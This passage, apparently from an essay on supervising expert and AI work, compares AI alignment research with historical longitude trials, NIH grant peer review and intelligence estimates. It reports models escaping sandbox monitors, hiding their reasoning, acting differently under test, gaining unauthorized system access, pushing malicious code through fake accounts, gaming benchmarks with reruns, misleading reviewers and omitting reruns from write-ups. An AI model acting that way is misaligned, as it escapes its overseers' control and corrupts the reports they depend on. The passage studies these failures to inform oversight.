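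A model's suspicion that it is being tested would do little harm if it were equally suspicious in real work. Like an employee who never knows when the inspector is coming, it would have the same reason to behave well at all times, and its behavior in tests would be a fair guide. The danger is that the model can tell tests from real work and behaves worse when it thinks the work is real. To rule this out, a developer would have to compare the model's suspicion and behavior in tests with those in ordinary use. A rate of 96% in tests alone is not enough. People also behave better during inspections, but their careers give them a reason to keep behaving well afterward.

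### Keeping the working

A developer can record nearly everything a model writes and does. Records of human researchers' work are much less complete, and 14.5% of the Dutch researchers admitted they frequently kept inadequate notes. A complete record lets investigators search it again when they learn what they should have looked for.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The scan missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Staff found them later while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. No employer could reread its human staff's work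 on that scale. But the fourth incident happened in January and was not found until August, so a complete record does not guarantee that anyone reads the right part of it in time.

The record is also becoming less informative because models can now do more of their thinking without writing it down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (Ifeng 凤凰网, 2026) reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when testers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is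 wrong.

AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Ifeng adds that the version tested had no safeguards, that the figure excludes the many runs in which the model refused, and that the monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

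There is good evidence that developers can keep and search a full record, but also that the record is becoming less useful. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Training the conscience

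If fear of punishment does not explain most scientists' honesty, their own standards presumably explain much of it, and a developer can try to train such standards into a model. Anthropic's written constitution for its Claude models resembles a professional code. In it, Anthropic asks the models, among other things, to behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them. An employer can teach human staff a code but cannot adjust them directly, and Fanelli found little evidence that training scientists about misconduct makes them less likely to commit it.

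There is strong evidence that instructions change a model's behavior. In the credence-goods experiment, one added sentence nearly eliminated undertreatment by AI sellers. There is much less evidence that training produces dispositions that hold in new situations and under pressure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the year's incidents partly to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier models' documentation, so it knew about them and had not managed to train them out.

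Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI investigated the July incident. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about why. The improvement may have come from better training, or the newer models may have been more aware that they were being tested.

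## Tests and demonstrations that a non-expert can read

A principal can sometimes judge an expert's results without following the work behind them. The British Parliament relied on this in 1714, when it offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, its position east or west. John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, tried to solve the problem with a clock. As Harrison explained in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767), the Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, so noon comes four minutes later for every degree a ship sails west. Sailors can find their local time from the sun. If a clock that keeps their home port's time reads 4 p.m. at local noon, they are 60 degrees west of home.

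Shipping Wonders of the World puts the largest error allowed for the full reward at about three seconds a day. Over a six-week voyage to the West Indies, that comes to about two minutes, or half a degree of longitude.

Hardly anyone could tell from Harrison's designs whether he would succeed. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* reports that even Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal and one of the commissioners who administered the longitude reward, felt unable to judge them and sent him to a clockmaker. A sea trial was easier to judge. In 1736, on the way home from testing Harrison's first sea clock, the ship's officers mistook one English headland for another. Harrison corrected them, and the ship turned out to be 60 miles off course.

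### A watch more accurate than the map

In 1761 Harrison's son William took a later timekeeper, a large watch now known as H4, to Jamaica. It lost about five seconds in six weeks, according to Guinness World Records' *First sea clock*. The Commissioners suspected luck, according to the Royal Naval Association's *from wooden clocks to a global royal navy* (2021). A watch can arrive with the right time by luck if its gains on some days cancel its losses on others.

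The trial also couldn't measure the watch's error accurately, because that required knowing the longitude of Jamaica, and nobody knew it well. Ocean Navigator compared a chart and three seamen's manuals of the period with the modern position of Port Royal and found them wrong by 32 to 60 seconds of time, so a measured error of five seconds means little.

A rough measurement is good enough for a test when the result clears the limit by a wide margin. For a second trial of John Harrison's watch, to Barbados in 1764, the Commissioners sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to determine the island's longitude from the moons of Jupiter. His result was 8.77 miles off the modern figure, according to *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies*. The Naval Historical Society of Australia gives the watch's error as 38.4 seconds in seven weeks, or 9.6 miles, so the measurement was almost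 as inaccurate as the watch. But the watch was allowed an error of about 30 miles, and it would have passed even if the two errors had added up.

The Commissioners still held back the money. A new act in 1765 promised Harrison £10,000 once he explained how the watch worked, and the other £10,000, less what he had already received, once other makers could produce similar watches. Harrison thought that he had already met the terms and that the Commissioners had changed the rules. He had a point, but the voyage had shown only that one watch worked, and the design was of little use to a navy if Harrison, by then an old man, was the only person who could build it. The watchmaker Larcum Kendall later built a copy, which James Cook took to sea.

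A further test led to a dispute among experts. In 1766 Maskelyne, by then Astronomer Royal, tried H4 at Greenwich for ten months and reported that it did badly. Harrison replied that the watch had been gaining about 17 seconds a day at a steady rate, which a navigator can subtract. In one six-week period it gained 11 minutes and 50 seconds. Uncorrected, that gain would cause an error of nearly three degrees of longitude, but subtracting the daily rate might leave only a very small error. Harrison also complained that Maskelyne had kept the key to the clock used for comparison, had put the watch in a sunny window and the thermometer in the shade, and had a stake in a rival method based on the moon.

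Harrison's analysis favored the watch. He calculated its daily gain from the same six weeks whose results he was defending, which guarantees that the watch shows no error at the end, and he left out the coldest days. Most readers would have had to take his conclusions on trust, which was his objection to Maskelyne's.

These trials suggest that a principal needs everyone to agree on the test's criterion, including any corrections, before the results come in. Someone without a stake in the outcome should do the measuring, and others should be able to repeat the success. Any failure also has to be visible before it does harm. The sea trials easily met that condition because the crews kept their own reckoning, so they would have been no worse off if the watch had stopped.

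### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Competent judges will agree on whether a watch is accurate to within two minutes after six weeks, so that is a crisp question. Parliament also wanted the method to be practicable at sea, which is a fuzzy criterion, and much of the quarrel was about that. Bowkis and colleagues, who take the distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy.

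Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Nobody can write down an exact rule for what counts as a bus in a photograph, but almost anyone can see whether there is one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, and they think alignment research involves many of them. One example is deciding what a set of experiments on today's models implies about the next model.

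On crisp tasks, AI systems can now match the best experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3.

At first its score looked lower. Chandra and colleagues had marked several more answers wrong, but when the experts who had supplied those problems looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers were correct. As in Jamaica, the reference answers were less accurate than what they were used to test. The experts could settle the matter by redoing the calculation. However, this kind of check finds only disagreements, so if an expert and the model had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to look again.

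Chandra and colleagues add that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in physics research, after somebody has built a theory and found a question worth asking about it. In their experience, current models are weaker at those earlier steps than at the calculation.

### Three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a precise metric improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In "normal science", which for Carlsmith includes biology, physics and mathematics, they also make looser judgments, such as whether an experiment was well designed. But scientists keep correcting these judgments with experiments and formal proofs, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people can do little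 more than think about whether a claim is right, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker.

Alignment research includes measurement, experiments and conceptual questions. A developer can measure how often a model flatters its users and run experiments to find out why. Whether a remedy will still work on a far more capable model is partly a conceptual question.

Carlsmith proposes automating measurable and experimental work first, then using a lot of it to find better ways to evaluate the rest. Suppose people can check physics problems of difficulty one and two, but not three. They can train a model on problems of difficulty one and test it on difficulty two. If it does well, they have some evidence about how it would do on difficulty three. AI researchers could run thousands of experiments like this. They could also test whether people judge better after hearing two AI systems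 debate a question, and whether tools for looking inside a model detect deception.

Carlsmith acknowledges that a model that deliberately misleads its developers could do well on difficulty two to gain their trust. He also doubts that debate would let a crowd of untrained workers assess new string theory. But he argues that the developers' task is easier, because they need to evaluate work at the level of the best human researchers, not yet work far beyond it.

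### Ten alignment failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), showed how much progress AI can make on alignment problems that existing benchmarks measure. The study, from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, covered ten faults: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, yielding to jailbreaks, and yielding to prompt injections. A jailbreak is a harmful request that a user has disguised, and a prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone has hidden in material the model reads.

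For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train the fault out of a small open model. Each copy proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The copies could see one another's results and build on them.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. If a model resisted 40% of attacks before training and 70% afterward, the method had closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, whose scores they combined with a geometric mean. If a method closed 80% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and none on the other, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero. A method therefore had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly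 damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Several measures made the score hard to game. The AI researchers never saw the test questions and did not know about a further, hidden benchmark. Before each training run, they had to write a short paper explaining the method, the data and why they expected it to work. The system froze the paper before any results came in, so the researchers could not change their explanation to fit the outcome. Another copy of Claude compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that trained on benchmark data or imitated a stronger model.

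The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. In tests with Petri, a tool that stages longer conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, they held for almost every fault. The result did not carry over when the AI researchers had only one benchmark to work with.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people had one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the AI result was the best of about 150. Still, the AI cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the people.

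Starting the AI from a human research idea had no measurable effect on its score either. In 30 runs that began this way, the AI scored about the same as in 30 runs where it chose its own direction. People directed this work by choosing the benchmarks.

Another copy of Claude later searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and Chen and colleagues excluded the 39 attempts (2.4%) in which it confirmed cheating. In 26 of these, the AI had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it had built training data that mimicked a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some attempts did more than one of these). Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for the fault it addressed. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that this search found, and Chen and colleagues caution that their AI researchers were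 not trying hard to avoid detection.

Another test was closer to a developer's real problem. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The trained model scored 65% in the Petri audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the examples targeted the same ten faults that the audit measured.

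A manager who cannot tell one training method from another can read most of these results. The expertise went into building the test, because someone had to decide which faults mattered, find benchmarks that measured them, and make sure the AI could not see the answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all their measures are proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and that the AI has no score to improve for a fault without a benchmark. Two of their own measures also gave conflicting results. When they required more novel methods, the method for sycophancy scored at least as well on the benchmarks but did worse in Petri.

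### Write-ups that look like success

Rerunning a method until it gets a good score can make a useless method look effective to a reader who sees only the best run. Suppose a method does nothing, and its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. A fresh test removes this gain.

Owen and Bye asked two models to invent a training technique, and both inflated their results with reruns. Their reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would have this effect. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up altogether. Both models also described their techniques in detail without making clear that these did little or already existed. Most sentences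 in the write-ups were accurate, so a reader checking for false statements would have found few. To measure Sol's gain, Owen and Bye had to discard the reruns, which left 35% of the human method's gain, and then allow for its technique slowing down training, which left 15%.

Honest reporting doesn't solve the problem when the research itself is poor. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published. The model had six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the AI's version as if reviewing it for a leading conference. Both graders rejected the papers they reviewed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

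The model had done nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented results. But it showed poor judgment, giving up promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and then presenting the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that it had tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no working signal existed.

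Anyone who counted experiments and checked that the code ran would have thought the week was productive. The reviewers saw the flaws because they knew the question from months of work on it, and a non-expert principal lacks that knowledge. AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws. But the model's own reviewer never accepted a draft, and both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether it could recognize a good one.

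Two papers are very little evidence, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but stronger models have come out since.

Fabrication has also been a problem, because a paper can read well even if nobody ran its experiments as described. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which introduces another test of AI research, cites earlier work in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks.

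### When failure comes too late

Chen and colleagues chose faults that have benchmarks, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about tasks that lack them. Training a model on people's approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. If training removes nine-tenths of the noticeable ones, 8 of those remain, along with the 20 that nobody notices. The reports are much better, but reviewers now miss 20 of the 28 remaining errors, or 71%, up from 20%. They may also check less carefully because they rarely find anything.

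AI mistakes may also differ from those reviewers know from human colleagues. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that builds a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could see the name and behave well. A human researcher probably wouldn't choose such a name, so a reviewer might not look for this mistake. And a solution for systems far more capable than people might depend on arguments that no human can follow.

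Science has survived many bad judgments because later experiments exposed them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and abandoned the idea only after experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime. But developers cannot test a very capable model by putting it where it could do serious damage and watching what happens, so they have to test something else and judge what the result implies. Of the conditions the sea trials met, the one alignment research most clearly lacks is that failures show up before they do harm.

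Leike is more hopeful. Carlsmith recounts that in 2022 Leike proposed that developers aim for a "minimum viable product" for alignment, which Carlsmith takes to mean AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best people. Developers would have to make only that system trustworthy, and it could then do much of the alignment work for more powerful ones. Like Wentworth's critics, Leike has also argued that evaluating such research is easier than producing it.

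Researchers already evaluate one another's work, but Carlsmith points out that they usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to do good research, and may have less reason to think so of a model. Researchers also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Bowkis and colleagues, citing Leike himself in 2025, say there has been minimal progress on training AI to do well at the fuzzy tasks that people judge badly.

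They suggest an experiment that could narrow the disagreement. Non-experts would supervise AI systems on tasks that only experts can easily check, with help from debate or other methods. Experts would then count the errors the non-experts missed. This would measure how well a principal can supervise work beyond her own understanding, but only where some human can still tell whether the work is right.

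## Grant peer review in science funding

For decades, research funders have supervised work beyond their understanding. The officials who award the money mostly cannot tell a good proposal in protein chemistry from a poor one, so they ask protein chemists to judge it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, works this way.

### One application's path

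Suppose a biologist asks the NIH for money to find out why some tumors stop responding to a drug. Congress has already set the budget of each NIH institute, which roughly determines how much the country will spend on cancer and on eye disease. NIH staff send her application to the National Cancer Institute, which would pay for the work, and to one of about 200 committees of outside scientists, which will judge its merit.

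An NIH official chooses the committee's members and keeps anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a recent co-author, away from the application. This official usually has a doctorate but doesn't need to know anything about drug resistance. Typically three members read the application closely and score it from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. The committee then discusses roughly the best-scoring half of its applications, and all its members score those. The NIH converts the average score into a percentile, which ranks the application against others the same committee has reviewed. A percentile of 5 means only about 5% did better.

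At the institute, a program officer recommends what to fund, an advisory council that includes members of the public reviews the recommendations, and the director decides. For decades the institutes generally funded applications in percentile order until the money ran out, and they called the worst percentile funded this way the payline. They also made exceptions. According to *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016), 13% of the NIH's standard research grants from 2003 to 2007 went to applications that had missed the payline. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Selected NIH Institutes Met Requirements for Documenting Peer Review* (2021) concluded that institutes could do more to track and explain their funding decisions.

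Scoring proposals is the only step that requires a specialist. Other people set the budget, divide it among fields, choose the reviewers, write the conflict-of-interest rules and sign the award. They can pass the direction test without understanding the science, because if Congress moves money from cancer to Alzheimer's disease, scientists will do more research on Alzheimer's. For the error test they depend on the reviewers' judgment, and researchers have been measuring the quality of that judgment for more than forty years.

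### Would another panel have agreed?

Cole, Cole and Simon published the classic experiment in 1981. According to *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985), they took 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, half of which the US National Science Foundation had funded. They sent all 150 to a second set of reviewers and ranked them by the new scores. The new ranking would have reversed the funding decision for about a quarter of the proposals. Tossing a coin would have reversed half, so the researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on its merits and its author, and about half on which reviewers it got.

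Harnad thought this was overdramatic. The two sets of average scores had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation implies that 27% to 30% of proposals will land in the top half with one set of reviewers and the bottom half with the other, so the count of reversals adds nothing new. The proposals most likely to switch halves are also those nearest the middle, where a wrong choice probably does the least harm. Each set also had only about four reviewers per proposal, and the two averages would have been closer with more.

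In a later experiment, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the NIH's procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement about the applications' quality (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*). Reviewers also had no common way of turning strengths and weaknesses into a score, so two people who found the same flaws might score an application differently. However, Jerrim and de Vries (2020) quote Pier and colleagues as saying that the process is random for grants "above a certain quality threshold", so reviewers might still have agreed about bad applications (*Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*).

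Discussion improved agreement within review panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. An official who sat in on one meeting would have seen the experts converge on an answer without learning that another panel had reached a different one.

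Adding reviewers works, but it takes a lot of them. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed reviews from four Norwegian funders, starting from a set of 134,991. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications and not from who reviewed them. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

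kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the Norwegian Cancer Society, the reliability of a single review (r) was 0.29. With the society's average of four to five reviews per application, reliability was 0.65. Eight reviews would raise it to 0.77, just above the 0.75 that researchers conventionally call good. The funder with the least reliable reviews would need fourteen per application to reach 0.75.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members did, though the researchers had expected them to agree more. Perhaps specialists notice real problems on which informed people differ. Very little of the disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently harsher than others, so correcting for harshness would hardly reduce it. Perfect agreement is not the goal either, because reviewers who always agree may be too alike to catch one another's mistakes.

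### Right on average, poor at ranking

Reviewers who disagree can still be right on average. In a study reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, Li and Agha (2015) compared reviewers' scores with results for 137,215 NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. They compared grants reviewed by the same committee in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution. Grants scored about ten percentile points worse had 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, and 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited. The reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals that an official could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

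Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in results. If you picked one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better percentile only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

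Peer review scores can help a funder get many more citations across thousands of grants and still be little help in choosing between two particular proposals. Fang and colleagues estimate that a grant at the 5th percentile (lower is better) receives on average 96 more citations than one at the 15th. That is a big advantage, since the median grant receives 116. But citations vary enormously, with a standard deviation of 574 in Li and Agha's full sample, because a few grants receive many times the average. If citations followed a bell curve, which they don't quite, the better-scored of two such grants would receive more citations about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

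Reviewers are better at judging the few standouts and the clearly flawed proposals than those in between, where most of the hard decisions fall. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. In an NIH trial with 836 applications, presented at the Peer Review Congress, reviewers ranked applications after their meetings and generally agreed on the best two or three. Fang and colleagues also found that grants with a percentile of 2 or better earned more citations than the rest.

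### Experts with a stake

The reviewers who know most about a proposal often work on the same problem, and may want it to be funded. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied NIH committee members who had cited an applicant's work, which suggests that their own work was close to it. They were better informed about such applications, but also biased. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding these reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, because the funder would lose some of their information. The estimate doesn't account for outsiders who may decide not to enter the field if conflict rules are lax.

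Letting applicants nominate some of their reviewers, as Britain's Economic and Social Research Council does, is harder to defend. Jerrim and de Vries analyzed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals to the council. Nominated reviewers almost always gave high scores, which were almost unrelated to independent reviewers' scores. Yet a good review from a nominee was strongly linked to winning the grant. A single negative review could lower the chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%, even for a proposal that other reviewers rated highly. An applicant may therefore gain a lot by nominating a friend to fill a place that might have gone to a critic.

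Experts may also be hard on unfamiliar ideas. A medical school invited research proposals on hormone-related disease, removed the names from all 150, and gave each of 142 faculty members 15 at random to score out of ten. Faculty members whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Since the assignment was random, closeness itself probably caused the difference. Faculty members also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, meaning those with the largest share of topic combinations new to the published literature. But nobody checked whether the novel proposals would have failed more often, so their lower scores may have been fair.

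### Drawing lots and funding people

If reviewers can recognize sound proposals but cannot rank them, a funder can stop asking for a ranking. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% and that the NIH then choose among these at random or according to its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants. A partial lottery saves reviewers' time and reduces the influence of their biases. It also lets the funder fairly compare similar proposals that did and did not get money, which ordinary peer review never does. The main risk is missing the few standout proposals, but a funder could fund those first and draw lots for the rest.

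Funders can also choose good scientists and let them choose the projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder, supports biologists for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared its investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who relied mainly on NIH grants. They estimated that the program nearly doubled the number of papers an investigator published that were among the 1% most cited. They also estimated that it increased by about a third the number that were cited less than the investigator's least-cited earlier paper. This pattern is consistent with the funding leading scientists to take more risks, though the institute may also have picked people whose promise did not yet show in their records.

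### Political appointees and the final signature

As long as the institutes followed the payline, reviewers had much of the real authority over grants, even though the directors formally awarded them. On August 7, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, that aimed to change this across the government. It required senior political appointees to review new funding announcements and discretionary grants, and to check that grants advanced the president's priorities. Agencies could still use peer review, but only as advice, and appointees were not to defer to it routinely. Agencies also had to write terms into grants that would let them cancel any that no longer served agency priorities.

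The case for the order is that taxpayers pay for the research and can vote out a president, but have no say over a committee of scientists. Those scientists also have interests of their own, as Li's results confirm. Critics objected that people who cannot judge research would be choosing it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned that appointees could stand between patients and clinical trials. In November 2025 the NIH announced a common funding strategy under which its institutes would stop relying on paylines. This gives directors more freedom, but makes it harder for outsiders to see when they depart from the reviewers' advice.

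There is little evidence about what happens when officials overrule reviewers. Li and Agha found that applications funded despite percentiles worse than 50 did better than their scores suggested. But these were only about 1% of grants, and the program officers who chose them usually had scientific training, so the result is weak evidence about appointees who reject proposals on political grounds. Such an appointee can direct research by rejecting subjects the government does not want studied, but approving a proposal because it fits the government's priorities does not make her more likely to notice unsound methods.

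### When AI systems apply

Bowkis and colleagues compare people supervising the later stages of automated alignment research to a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. AI systems would propose and carry out lines of research, while people would judge the results and allocate resources. Peer review would protect these people only if the reviewers understood the work as well as the applicant does, had no stake in it, and could keep up with it.

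Human reviewers are already struggling to keep up with applications. In July 2025 the NIH said that some researchers were submitting large numbers of applications, possibly with the help of AI, and that one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency limited each researcher to six a year and ruled out applications that AI had substantially written. An AI company could more easily set a similar quota for its own models, because it controls how many proposals they write. Without a quota, a lottery would do worse than ordinary review, because anyone who can produce 40 acceptable proposals would get 40 chances to win.

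A quota on proposals does not reduce the number of results that someone has to check afterward. Bowkis and colleagues expect the volume of results to make reviewers hurry and miss more. An AI could pick out the most important papers, but people would then have to trust its judgment of importance. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. Developers would test the new studies by checking whether another AI that had seen only those studies could predict the conclusions of the original research.

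It will also be harder to find reviewers of equal ability. The NIH can usually find a biologist as good as the applicant, but once AI researchers surpass people in a field, only other AI systems can match them. Models could write the eight to fourteen reviews that Norwegian funders would need for each application at very little cost. But the formula behind those numbers assumes independent reviewers, and copies of a model are likely to share mistakes. If fourteen copies agreed, they could mislead an official in the same way as the panel that talked itself into agreement.

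AI reviewers may also be biased. Funders can remove the names from proposals, as the medical school did, but Bowkis and colleagues note that models can tell who wrote a text from subtle clues. A model might therefore recognize a proposal written by another copy of itself and favor it.

A funder can check an AI reviewer for bias, though, by submitting the same proposal once under a famous name and once under an unknown one. It can also plant flaws in sound proposals and count how many the reviewer finds. The test should also include some excellent proposals, because a reviewer that rejects everything, as the one in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did, will catch every planted flaw.

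AI also weakens one of the main reasons for reviewing proposals. Funders try to predict which projects will succeed because a project run by people can take years and cost millions of dollars. When an AI researcher can finish a project in hours, it may be cheaper to run it than to review the proposal. Chen and colleagues did this with methods for correcting alignment faults, but they had benchmarks to score the results. Without a score, people still have to decide which lines of research deserve more resources, and Bowkis and colleagues count this among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

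A funder also needs less from its reviewers than an AI company does when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The NIH can accept many failures for the sake of a few discoveries. Li and Agha found that reviewers were good at spotting future hits but no better than the applicants' records at screening out work that was rarely cited. Rarely cited work doesn't necessarily contain serious errors, but nothing in these studies suggests that reviewers are good at catching errors either. A company could reasonably copy grant review to choose its AI systems' next research projects, but it would need much stronger checks before relying on a single result from that research to release a model.

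## How policymakers use intelligence assessments they cannot verify

A president deciding whether to invade a country cannot hedge as a research funder can by backing several projects, and he may have to rely on a single report. He usually cannot check it, because the evidence comes from informants he will never meet and photographs he could not interpret. Intelligence agencies have spent decades working out how to write for readers in this position.

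Policymakers rarely see the raw intelligence. Officers collect informants' stories, intercepted calls and satellite images, and analysts compare these and write up what they think. In the United States, their conclusions reach the president in two main forms. A National Intelligence Estimate is a long paper that the agencies write and agree on together, and the President's Daily Brief is a set of short items on current events. The informants' names, and many of the doubts about their reliability, stay inside the agencies.

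In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, one of the founders of American intelligence analysis, describes an officer briefing his superiors about a new airfield. The officer says that it has a 10,000-foot runway, that it is almost certainly military, and that the country will probably lengthen the runway sooner or later. A camera recorded the runway. The officer infers the military purpose, partly because all the aircraft parked there are military. The other government may not have decided yet whether to extend the runway. Kent observed that the most important passages in intelligence papers are mostly inferences and guesses, because governments guard most closely what others most want to know. Unless the officer says which of his statements are observations, inferences or guesses, his listeners cannot tell how much he knows.

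### Words for odds

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped approve the wording, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

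Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "almost certain" meant about 93% and "probable" about 75%. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that this gave language a false precision. They also said that many readers would miss the exact meaning, which Kent conceded. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey from the same period, found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other expressions.

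The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, now prescribes a scale in its *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015).

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

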